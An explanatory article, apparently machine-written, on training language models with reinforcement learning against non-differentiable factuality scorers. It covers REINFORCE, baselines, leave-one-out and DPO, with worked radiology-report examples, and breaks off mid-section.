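# Training Text Generators on Non-Differentiable Factuality Rewards with Reinforcement Learning

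## Why a factuality score cannot train a text generator directly

Reinforcement learning on factuality rewards is a way to train a language model to make fewer false statements. A program grades each finished text for accuracy, and training makes the model more likely to produce texts with high grades. Researchers have applied the method to models that draft radiology reports and to chatbots that answer open questions. They need it because they cannot use calculus to trace the grade back through the grading program and into the model, which would be the obvious approach.

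A text generator is a language model seen as a probability distribution over texts. Given an input $x$, such as a question or a chest X-ray, the model assigns every entry in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The entries are tokens, meaning words or pieces of words. A sampling routine picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model computes fresh probabilities for the next position. The probability of a whole text $y$ of $T$ tokens is therefore a product:

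$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$.

### Learning by imitation

The parameters are usually set by likelihood training, which adjusts them to raise the probability that the model gives to each word of a human-written text. It does this by reducing the sum of $-\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ over all positions. Every step in computing this sum is smooth, so the backpropagation algorithm can compute the gradient, which lists how a tiny change in each parameter would change the sum.

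This sum weights every word equally. If the model gives the human's word a probability of one half, the loss at that position is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, whether the word is the "no" in a diagnosis or an "observed" where "seen" would have done as well. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), who trained summarizers at OpenAI, wrote in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the objective does not distinguish made-up facts from a harmless choice of synonym. They added that it pushes the model to imitate the bad human texts in the collection along with the good ones.

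A model can learn to add unsupported claims even from good human texts. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied models trained on BBC articles and their one-sentence summaries. In the summaries, the journalists often included true background that was not in the article. A model that imitates them learns to add background too, even when it lacks the knowledge to get it right. More than 70% of the single-sentence summaries in the study contained material that the article did not support. Those systems are long obsolete, but models are still trained to maximize next-token likelihood. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, argue that more pretraining alone cannot eliminate false statements, because this objective does not enforce correctness.

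Another weakness of likelihood training is that the model always continues a human's text during training but continues its own text in use. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, call this mismatch exposure bias and warn that errors accumulate as the text grows. Mixing some of the model's own words into the training prefixes is an awkward fix, as they show with an example. If the human sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far produced "I took a walk", the target for the fifth word still comes from the human sentence, so training pushes the model to write "walk" twice.

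The harm from exposure bias is less settled than the textbook account suggests. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) gave a likelihood-trained model long prefixes with their words shuffled, and the model still continued them with fairly good text. But the more recent *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the outputs of larger models and compared its predictions after their text with its predictions after its own. It concluded that the small model's errors accumulate quickly once it is continuing its own text.

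The shuffling test is weak reassurance about factual accuracy, since a fluent continuation of a wrong diagnosis is still wrong. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that likelihood training presents every prefix as correct, so a model that makes a mistake builds on it. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found more errors in the later parts of biographies by three commercial systems of the time. They suspected error propagation, but also thought the order of facts could contribute, since biographies open with nationality and profession, which come up often in training data, and reach the obscure facts later.

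### Resembling a correct text is not being correct

One remedy would be to grade the whole text by its similarity to a reference text, a human-written report or summary for the same input. ROUGE-L, a common measure of this similarity, finds the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, and converts its length into a score between 0 and 1.

*Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary* (Zhang, Merck and colleagues, 2019) shows what such a score can miss. A radiologist had summarized a chest X-ray as showing a pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and continuing fluid around both lungs. One candidate summary opened with "no pneumothorax is observed" and then matched the radiologist's word for word. It scored 0.77. Another gave both findings correctly in slightly different words and scored 0.44. The false summary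 scored higher because a single word reversed the diagnosis. In practice, about 30% of an earlier radiology summarizer's outputs contained factual errors or inconsistencies.

The grade therefore has to come from something that checks facts, which requires first defining "fact". A text can contradict its source, or it can contradict the world. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives a clear example of the first, where a summary gives 2021 as the year the first Ebola vaccine was approved and the source gives 2019. The survey also describes a summary that mentions Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine. Its source doesn't mention the trials, so it can't be used to check whether the claim is true.

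Researchers usually call a contradiction of the source an intrinsic hallucination and an unsupported addition an extrinsic one. An addition may be true. One model in the study by Maynez and colleagues correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, though the article never gave the year. But over 90% of the additions in their sample were wrong. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) uses the terms faithfulness for agreement with the source and factuality for agreement with the world. The two conflict when the source contains a falsehood, because a faithful summary repeats it, as *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) points out.

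A scorer is a program or model that reads a finished text and returns a number for its factuality or clinical accuracy. Its builder must choose what to check the text against. Zhang and colleagues used the reference text, a summary written by a radiologist. Their scorer runs the CheXpert labeler on the generated and reference summaries to extract whether conditions such as pneumonia are present, then returns the share of conditions on which the two summaries agree. This measures agreement with the radiologist, so a generated summary scores lower if it includes a finding that the radiologist left out.

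Open-ended answers usually have no reference text, so the scorer has to break them up. Min and colleagues split a text into claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and look for each claim in a chosen body of evidence. The share that the evidence supports is the text's factual precision:

$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of claims in } y \text{ that the evidence supports}}{\text{number of claims in } y}$$

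An answer with 40 claims, 30 of them supported, has a factual precision of 0.75. The study used Wikipedia as its evidence and deliberately defined support relative to a named source rather than to global truth. Its measure also ignores whatever the text leaves out.

### Where the gradient is lost

Suppose a scorer gives a generated text 0.75. Raising that score with gradients, the way likelihood training lowers its loss, requires knowing how the score changes with the text and how the text changes with the model's parameters. The chain rule would multiply these two derivatives to get the gradient, but neither is available here.

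The first obstacle is that a small change in the model's parameters usually leaves the sampled text unchanged. For example, the model might give "no" a probability of 0.6 and "a" a probability of 0.4 at some position, and the sampling routine picks "no". If a small parameter change lowers the probability of "no" to 0.599, the routine will almost certainly pick "no" again with the same random draw. The text and its score stay the same, so the derivative is zero. Very occasionally, the change switches the choice to "a" and the score jumps. Because the score is flat almost everywhere and jumps in between, its derivative doesn't show which way to adjust the parameters.

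Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) met this obstacle in *SeqGAN* when they tried to adapt a method from image generation, in which one network learns to tell real examples from generated ones and its gradient guides the network that generates them. Following the gradient can make a pixel slightly lighter, but a text generator chooses from a fixed vocabulary, so it cannot change a word slightly. Larger models still have this problem. *NeuroMAS* (2026), which trains several language models to work together, also starts from the premise that a reward cannot be differentiated through sampled tokens.

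The scorer is often non-differentiable too. The CheXpert labeler parses sentences into grammatical structures and applies a series of rules to them. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, uses a scorer that extracts claims with a language model, sends queries to Google Search, and has a language model judge each claim. The search results have no derivative with respect to the generated text. Including a neural network in the scorer doesn't help much either. *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards* (Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues, 2022) uses a neural model called RadGraph to extract medical entities and their relations, but then compares the results for two reports as sets. An entity with its label is either in both sets or not, and the paper accordingly calls its reward function non-differentiable.

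Many scorers are single neural networks from end to end, but even these cannot pass a gradient to the generator. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) observe in *∇-Reasoner* that most reward models, the learned scorers common in language-model training, are differentiable because they are ordinary neural classifiers. They are differentiable with respect to their inputs, which are the lists of numbers (embeddings) that represent each token. The gradient reaches those embeddings but not the generator, because the tokens are chosen by sampling, which is not differentiable.

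There are ways to bridge that gap. The best known comes from *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016), which replaces the hard pick of one token with a smooth blend. Let $\ell_i$ be the model's raw score for token $i$ and $g_i$ some random noise. The weight of token $i$ in the blend is

$$\tilde{y}_i = \frac{\exp((\ell_i + g_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp((\ell_j + g_j)/\tau)}$$

Nearly all the weight falls on one token when the temperature $\tau$ is low, and it spreads across more tokens as $\tau$ rises. A blend of 90% "no" and 10% "a" is not a word, but it varies smoothly with the parameters, so a gradient can pass through it.

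*GRADE* (Nel, 2026) used the idea to train Qwen3-4B to write positive film reviews, with a neural sentiment classifier as scorer. The best variant feeds real tokens forward and sends the gradient back through the blend. Its average test reward was 0.763, compared with 0.617 for REINFORCE, the basic method of learning from sampled texts and their rewards, and 0.510 for PPO, a more elaborate relative. The variant that used blends in both directions scored 0.590.

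This is a respectable result, but it covers one easy task and does little for factuality. The gradient is biased because it belongs to the smoothed problem, not the real one. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) also warns that the blends fed to a scorer are unlike anything it was trained on. The decisive limit, as Nel states, is that the scorer must share the generator's vocabulary, which excludes arbitrary external reward functions. Blending lets a gradient pass through the sampling step, but a rule-based labeler or a web search doesn't produce a gradient in the first place. Training with the stricter fact-checkers as scorers therefore has to work without a gradient from the scorer.

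### The training loop

Training can instead maximize the average score over the texts the model might write. Suppose the model can write only two summaries, a false one with probability 0.6 and a true one with probability 0.4, and the scorer gives them 0 and 1. The score of a single sampled summary jumps between 0 and 1, but the average over many samples is 0.4, and it rises smoothly as the parameters shift probability towards the true summary. Computing the gradient of this average requires the scorer's values but not its derivative.

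The reward, written $r(x,y)$, is the number that training tries to raise, and it can combine several scorers. In general the target is the expected reward:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{y} p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

The sum runs over every possible text, so it cannot be computed exactly. Ranzato and colleagues give figures for the models of 2015 of a 10,000-word vocabulary and sentences of 10 to 30 words, which allow between $10^{40}$ and $10^{120}$ possible texts. Training therefore estimates the direction of improvement from a few sampled texts, and this estimate is the policy gradient.

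In practice this becomes a loop. The model takes an input and writes one or more texts, the scorer grades them, and an update shifts probability towards the texts that scored above a baseline. The updated model then takes the next input. The loop has to start from a model that has already learned to write through likelihood training, because random strings of words would rarely earn a useful score.

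Zhang and colleagues trained a model to summarize the findings section of a radiology report. The model sampled one summary, and the reward combined agreement on the extracted conditions with ROUGE-L. They also kept some likelihood training, because earlier work had found that training on the reward alone can make summaries less readable.

Grading is the slow part when answers are open-ended. The fact-checker that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues adapted originally took two minutes per answer, far too long for a step that training repeats thousands of times. They cut this to under five seconds by running its searches and model calls in parallel. Chen, Asai and colleagues simplified the check. They collect web pages for each question before training. A language model then compares the whole answer with the relevant passages in one pass and returns 0 if it finds any contradiction and 1 if it finds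 none.

Reinforcement learning removes much of both problems with likelihood training. The model learns from text it wrote itself, including its mistakes, and the weight given to a word like "no" depends on how much it affects the score. But the feedback is less detailed. Likelihood training provides a target for every word, whereas this kind of scorer returns one number for an answer that may be hundreds of words long, without showing which words were responsible for it.

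## Turning a score into a gradient

The expected reward weights each text's score by its probability. Adjusting the parameters changes the probabilities but not the scores, since a report with a given wording earns the same 0.9 whichever model wrote it. The gradient therefore acts only on the probabilities:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

This sum still has far too many terms to compute. Sampling can estimate a sum if each term carries the probability of its text as a weight, and here a gradient stands where the weight should be. The derivative of a logarithm brings the weight back. Since $\nabla \log u = \nabla u / u$, it follows that $\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta = p_\theta \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$, and therefore

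$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

The right-hand side is an average over texts drawn from the model. A program can estimate it by drawing $N$ texts, scoring each one and averaging:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r(x,y^{(i)})\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y^{(i)} \mid x)$$

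A single sampled text is enough to estimate the gradient. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) named this method REINFORCE. According to *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019), several groups had already derived the estimator in the 1960s, one of them while working on nuclear reactor design.

The log-probability of a text is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and its gradient, $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, is the same one that likelihood training would compute if a human had written $y$. REINFORCE is thus likelihood training on the model's own text, weighted by the score. A score of 0.9 makes the text more likely, a score of 0 changes nothing, and a negative score makes the text less likely. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, implements this in three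 lines of code, which add up the token log-probabilities, multiply the sum by the reward and run ordinary backpropagation.

### Why the scorer needs no derivative

The score enters the formula only as a number, so any scorer that can grade a finished text will do.

The estimate is also unbiased, meaning that its average over all the texts the model might draw equals the true gradient. This follows from the derivation as long as the texts come from the model whose log-probabilities appear in the formula. Training often relaxes this condition to save time. Lambert describes taking one to four update steps on each batch of texts, so any steps after the first use texts from a slightly outdated model. PPO corrects for this by multiplying each term by the ratio of the new probability to the old one. It also ignores updates that would push the ratio too far from 1, which makes training steadier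 but means the estimate is no longer exactly unbiased.

The scorer may itself be random. If a language-model judge gives the same answer 0.8 on one run and 0.6 on the next, Williams's theorem still holds, and training follows the gradient of the judge's average score.

A subtler case arises when the reward depends on the model's own parameters. Many training runs include a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving its probabilities away from those of the starting model $p_0$. The reward becomes $r(x,y) - \beta \log \big(p_\theta(y \mid x)/p_0(y \mid x)\big)$, where $\beta$ sets the size of the charge. Differentiating this expected reward produces an extra term, because the parameters now appear inside the reward as well. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, show that the extra term is zero for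 a KL penalty. It is a multiple of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

and the probabilities always add up to 1, whatever the parameters are.

The gradient estimates are unbiased for the expected score, which can differ from truthfulness. If a labeler consistently misreads a phrase in a way that raises the score, the estimates will on average push the model towards that phrase. Drawing more samples reduces the variance of the estimates but doesn't correct this error.

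### A report writer with one decision

Suppose a model that writes radiology reports makes only one choice, whether to mention a particular finding. It mentions it with probability $p = 0.2$. The report scores 0.9 if it mentions the finding and 0.7 if it doesn't, so the expected reward is $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.74$.

The model computes the probability from a raw score $z$, called a logit, as $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The slope of this curve is $p(1-p) = 0.16$, so the true gradient of the expected reward with respect to the logit is $0.16 \times (0.9 - 0.7) = 0.032$. The gradient is positive, so training should make the mention more likely.

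Computing this required both scores. REINFORCE with one sample has only the score of the report that the model happened to write. For a two-way choice like this, Williams shows that the gradient of the log-probability is $1 - p$ if the model mentions the finding and $-p$ if it doesn't. The estimate therefore takes one of two values:

| Report | Probability | Score | Gradient of log-probability | Estimate |
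|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the finding | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Omits the finding | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.2 | −0.14 |

The estimates average to the correct gradient: $0.2 \times 0.72 - 0.8 \times 0.14 = 0.032$. But one estimate is more than 20 times too large and the other has the wrong sign. Their standard deviation is about 0.34, nearly 11 times the gradient. Four updates out of five make the model less likely to mention the finding, because omitting it still scores 0.7, and any positive score reinforces what the model wrote. The model improves on average only because the rarer updates are much larger.

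Most of this noise comes from the part of the score that doesn't depend on whether the report mentions the finding. Both reports earn at least 0.7, so the score is a constant 0.7 plus a bonus of 0.2 for the mention. The constant contributes 0.56 or −0.14 to the estimate. These contributions average to zero, by Korbak's identity, but have a standard deviation of 0.28. The bonus contributes 0.16 or 0, which average to the full gradient of 0.032 with a standard deviation of 0.064. The two parts rise and fall together, so their standard deviations add up to the total of 0.344, and the constant accounts for more than four fifths of it.

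A scorer that returned 0.2 and 0 instead of 0.9 and 0.7 would give the same gradient with far less noise. Averaging $N$ samples divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{N}$. Reducing it to half the size of the gradient takes about 460 reports with the original scores and 16 with the shifted ones. This reduction in noise is the reason for subtracting a baseline from the reward.

Noise can also affect where training ends up. Williams discusses a simple learner with two choices and rewards of 0 or 1, which always settles permanently on one choice. Its average update favors the better choice, but it has some chance of settling on the worse one. He compares this to a random walk that stops at either of two barriers and can hit one even if it tends to drift towards the other. A report writer could get stuck similarly if a run of omissions made the mention so unlikely that the model almost never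 produced it again.

### Other sources of noise

Good texts that the model rarely writes are hard to learn from. If the report writer mentions the finding with probability 0.01 instead of 0.2, the standard deviation rises from 11 times the gradient to about 45 times. Shifting the scores to 0.2 and 0 helps less than before, leaving the standard deviation at about 10 times the gradient, because 99 reports in 100 still omit the finding and so provide no information about the score for mentioning it. Lambert notes that variance is higher when rewards are sparse, with samples scoring 0 or 1 instead of clustering. Chen, Asai and colleagues use a reward of this type, an all-or-nothing check for contradictions.

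Long texts add noise because a single score multiplies the gradient of every token. Most tokens have no effect on the score, and their contributions cancel only on average. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* states that the variance grows linearly with the number of dimensions of the sample. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* shows that it can grow quadratically if the score is a sum over many parts. Factual precision avoids quadratic growth because it is a share and cannot exceed 1, but each claim then has less effect on the score. In an answer with 40 claims, correcting one raises the score by only 0.025, while the level common to all the scores, which causes most of the noise, stays the same.

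A noisy scorer adds variance to the estimate. If the scores in the example vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise in the estimate rises only from 0.344 to 0.346 with the original scores, but from 0.064 to 0.075 with the shifted scores. Scorer noise therefore matters more once the common level is subtracted, and no baseline can remove it. Scoring each text several times or sampling more texts reduces its effect.

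Researchers disagree about how much this hurts in practice. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue that high variance is mostly a problem for models that start from random or weak parameters. A pretrained language model already concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens at each position, so its updates are less erratic. They tested this by varying a PPO setting that reduces variance but adds some bias. On a model based on Llama-7B, the reward fell steadily as they adjusted it to reduce variance, and the unbiased version did best. But their runs still used baselines, and their rewards came from a learned model of human preferences. A factuality check that returns 0 for nearly every answer to a hard question would be a tougher test of their argument.

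### One action or many

In reinforcement learning, a learner takes actions and receives rewards. For a text generator, an action can be either a single token, chosen based on the text so far, or the whole text. Ahmadian and colleagues favor treating the whole text as one action, since a scorer that evaluates only finished texts gives no true reward for the intermediate steps.

With one reward at the end and no discounting, both descriptions lead to the same REINFORCE formula. The gradient for the whole text is the sum of the gradients for its tokens, each multiplied by the same final score. A correct sentence in a bad report therefore receives the same blame as the false one next to it. Williams also proved this version unbiased, but reported that it learned especially slowly because it spreads credit or blame evenly over everything that came before the reward.

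*Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single score for the whole text gives a gradient that points in the right direction on average, even if some words deserve more credit than others. Suppose every word has its own true reward, which nobody can observe, and the text's score is the sum of these rewards. When the sum multiplies the gradient for the tenth word, it includes the rewards of the first nine. The tenth word could not have affected those rewards, so their contribution averages to zero, for the same reason that a constant's does. This leaves the rewards of the tenth word and everything after it, which are the same rewards that a method with access to word rewards would use.

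So finer rewards that add up to the same score can reduce the noise but do not correct the average direction, and they may not be worth the extra computation. One way to get them is to sample several continuations from each step of an answer and score the results. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), a study of reasoning tasks, these continuations made up 91% of the tokens generated, and a small model trained this way ended 14.3 percentage points behind one trained on final answers alone with the same number of tokens.

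### Other routes from a score to an update

REINFORCE works with any scorer, but its gradient estimates are noisy. Several other methods avoid the noise or the repeated sampling, but each has drawbacks.

Continuous relaxations such as the Gumbel-softmax blend give biased gradient estimates. *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (He and Wu, 2026) shows that, for common discrete variables, no estimator that relies on the scorer's slope at the sampled points can be unbiased for every differentiable scorer. In the report writer example, suppose 0 stands for omitting the finding and 1 for mentioning it. If a smooth scoring curve passes through 0.7 at 0 and 0.9 at 1 but is flat at both points, a method that uses only slopes would estimate a gradient of zero, when the true gradient is 0.032.

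Relaxations usually give less noisy gradients, but not always. A low temperature keeps the blends close to real tokens but makes the gradient noisier, and a high temperature does the reverse. In Nel's film-review experiment, the gradient variance was 0.050 for REINFORCE, 0.003 for the variant that fed real tokens forward, and 68 for the variant that used blends in both directions. The last result is hard to reconcile with Nel's argument that, under mild conditions, the relaxed gradient is never the noisier one. *Neural Machine Translation with Gumbel-Greedy Decoding* (2017) also found that feeding mixtures of words back into a translation model causes errors that can build up along the sentence.

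When a scorer has no derivative, researchers can train a neural network to approximate it and use the network's gradient. The network learns to match the scorer on real texts, but its slopes between those texts may be wrong. Sampling also still blocks the gradient unless researchers add a relaxation. Even as a plain reward, a neural measure can be a poor substitute for a specialized one. Zhang and colleagues found that neural similarity measures such as BERTScore worked poorly on radiology reports because they had mostly learned from web and news text.

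A simpler approach is to sample several texts, keep the one with the highest score and run likelihood training on it. Ahmadian and colleagues test a version called RAFT and point out that it does not make full use of the other samples. If the report writer produces four reports, at least one mentions the finding 59% of the time, and training then reinforces the mention. In the other 41% of cases, all four reports omit the finding, and training reinforces the omission because the method still keeps the highest-scoring report. The method also discards the size of the difference between scores, so a lead of 0.002 counts as much as a lead of 0.2.

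Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs only pairs of texts for the same input, with a label for which is better. A factuality scorer can supply the labels. The method starts from the reward with a KL penalty, for which Korbak and colleagues derive the best possible model:

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \big(p^*(y \mid x)/p_0(y \mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, but it is the same for both texts in a pair and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. DPO puts the model being trained in the place of $p^*$ and minimizes

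$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_+ \mid x)}{p_0(y_+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_- \mid x)}{p_0(y_- \mid x)}\right)$$

where $y_+$ is the better text, $y_-$ is the worse one, and $\sigma$ is the same curve that turned the logit into a probability. This is an ordinary smooth loss, and once the pairs exist, training needs neither new samples nor the scorer.

The drawback is that the model learns which text is better but not how good either one is. A pair scored 0.9 and 0.7 gives the same training signal as a pair scored 0.3 and 0.1. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that both texts may be better than what the model currently writes, or both worse, so an update can make a good text less likely or a bad one more likely. The loss depends only on the gap between the two terms, so it can fall even when the better text becomes less probable, as long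 as the worse one loses probability faster.

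## Reducing variance with baselines computed from samples

Subtracting a baseline, $b$, from every score removes most of the noise that comes from their common level, which is 0.7 for the report writer. What remains of the reward is the advantage. The estimate from one sampled text becomes

$$\hat g = \big(r(x,y) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Training now makes a text more likely if it scores above the baseline and less likely if it scores below, even when all the scores are high.

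### Why the average gradient stays the same

Subtracting $b$ changes the average estimate by $-\mathbb{E}[\,b\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\,]$. Suppose that $b$ is independent of the sampled text $y$, so that for a given input the text carries no information about $b$. The average of the product is then the product of the averages:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,b\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big] = \mathbb{E}[b]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}[b]\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

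The second factor is zero, as it was for the KL penalty. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, give this proof and add that the baseline may depend on the model's parameters. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, extend it to single tokens, whose baselines may also depend on the preceding tokens. The baseline must not depend on the choice it is used to evaluate. For example, if $b$ were the text's own score, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing.

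The baseline therefore affects only the noise. The table shows this for the report writer, which mentions the finding with probability 0.2 and receives a reward of 0.9 if it does and 0.7 if it doesn't. The last column gives the number of reports that training must average to reduce the standard deviation to half the true gradient of 0.032.

| Baseline | Estimate if mentioned | Estimate if omitted | Standard deviation | Reports needed |
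|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | −0.14 | 0.344 | 462 |
| 0.70, score of the most probable report | 0.16 | 0 | 0.064 | 16 |
| 0.74, mean reward | 0.128 | 0.008 | 0.048 | 9 |
| 0.86, best possible | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0 | 1 |

The best baseline is higher than the mean reward. For a single parameter, let $g$ be the derivative of the log-probability. The variance of the estimate is $\mathbb{E}[(r-b)^2 g^2]$ minus the square of the true gradient, and it is smallest at

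$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\,r\,g^2\,]}{\mathbb{E}[\,g^2\,]}$$

The best baseline is an average of the scores, with each text weighted by $g^2$. In the example, $g$ is 0.8 for a mention and −0.2 for an omission, so each mention counts 16 times as much as each omission, which raises the baseline towards 0.9. The noise disappears only because the example has two outcomes. A language model has billions of parameters, each with its own best baseline, so practical methods use an estimate of the mean reward.

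The estimate of the mean that takes the least computation is a running average of all the rewards so far, one of the baselines that Ahmadian and colleagues tested. Its weakness is that it is the same for every input. If the average is 0.7, an easy X-ray whose reports all score above 0.9 will have only positive advantages, and a hard one whose reports all score below 0.5 will have only negative ones. Shifting all of an input's advantages up or down in this way doesn't change the gradient on average, but it adds the kind of noise that a baseline is meant to remove.

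PPO gets a baseline for each input by training a second network, called a value model, to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) points out that this network is typically about as large as the text generator. It must also make a prediction at every token, although usually only the last token receives a score. The alternatives below don't need a value model because they compute the baseline from texts that the generator writes for the same input.

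### The most probable text as a baseline

Self-critical sequence training, the method of Rennie and colleagues, has the model write one extra text $\hat y$ by always taking its most probable next word. The score of this greedy text is the baseline:

$$A = r(x,y) - r(x,\hat y)$$

The method requires generating and scoring one more text. If the finished model will decode greedily, the method also matches training to how the model will be used, because training raises the probability only of texts that score higher than the model's current greedy output.

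Rennie and colleagues trained image-captioning models on CIDEr, a non-differentiable measure of how closely a caption resembles human ones. Averaged over four runs, the CIDEr score was 110.4 for REINFORCE without a baseline, 113.2 with a learned baseline, and 113.8 for the self-critical method. Most of the improvement therefore came from having a baseline. The self-critical method did slightly better than the learned baseline and didn't require learning one.

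However, the score of one greedy text can be far from the mean. Sampling sometimes picks an improbable word, and early in training most of the sampled captions scored well below the greedy one. During the first pass through the data, the gradient variance was much higher than with the learned baseline. When every sample scores below the baseline, the updates only make texts less likely, without favoring anything better. The report writer has a different problem because its greedy report omits the finding. The four samples out of five that also omit it have an advantage of exactly zero, so they contribute nothing.

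### The other samples as a baseline

If training samples $k$ texts for the same input, the mean reward of the others can serve as the baseline for each one:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

This is the leave-one-out baseline. The model draws each text separately, so the rewards of the others are independent of text $i$ and the proof applies. Unlike the greedy baseline, it doesn't require generating an extra text. In *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019) used the method to train a model that plans short routes through a set of cities. The model needed less data to reach the same performance. The idea is older, and Lawson, Chiu and colleagues (2017) had already used the name in *Learning Hard Alignments with Variational Inference*, which covers work on speech recognition.

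Sampling and scoring a group of texts takes computation. A search-based fact-checker, for example, has to run once for each text. The baseline is also noisy when the group is small. With groups of four, the report writer's estimates have a standard deviation of 0.027 with the leave-one-out baseline, compared with 0.024 if the mean reward were known exactly, 0.032 with the self-critical baseline and 0.172 with no baseline. With only two samples, the self-critical baseline has a slightly lower standard deviation than leave-one-out, 0.045 compared with 0.047, but it needs a third text.

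Experiments on captioning show the same pattern. In *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, Luo (2020) sampled five captions per image and compared the leave-one-out and greedy baselines on four model designs. Leave-one-out scored 0.8 to 3.0 CIDEr points higher on all four. Its gradient variance was lower throughout training, and it ran slightly faster because it needed no greedy caption. But when Luo used the score of a single extra sample as the baseline, CIDEr was 122.1, compared with 122.7 for the greedy baseline. Over five runs of a longer training schedule, the average gain from leave-one-out was only 0.6 points.

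A confident model may write the same report three times out of four, and scoring the copies adds no new information. *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling Without Replacement* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2020) derives an unbiased estimator for samples that never repeat. Ordinary leave-one-out would not be valid for such samples because excluding earlier texts makes each draw depend on the others. The estimator corrects for this dependence with additional weights.

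Ahmadian and colleagues ran the main comparison for larger language models. They trained models of about seven billion parameters on learned rewards for human preference, then used GPT-4 to compare the models' outputs with texts that people had written or preferred. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each method won.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
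| Leave-one-out, 4 samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| Leave-one-out, 2 samples | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE, running average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

Leave-one-out did best in every column, and even REINFORCE with a running average beat PPO. The size of the lead over PPO is less certain. On the dialogue data, PPO's Llama model wrote only 16.5 tokens per answer, compared with 60.6 for leave-one-out with four samples, so poor settings may have hurt the PPO run. The better baseline also does not account for all of the gain over REINFORCE, because averaging over several texts per prompt reduces noise too.

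In another test, closer to training with an unreliable fact-checker, they added random noise to the rewards and compared leave-one-out with RAFT, which trains only on the best-scoring text. At the two higher noise levels, RAFT's true reward fell much further than leave-one-out's, because noise can easily put the wrong text at the top of the ranking.

Leave-one-out baselines are still used to train reasoning models. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) used them to train models of up to eight billion parameters on mathematics, with 32 samples per question.

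### Rewards that depend on the rest of the group

The guarantee fails if changing one text changes the rewards of the others. This happens when a scorer ranks the texts in a group, gives a bonus for being different from the rest, or treats agreement between answers as a sign of truth.

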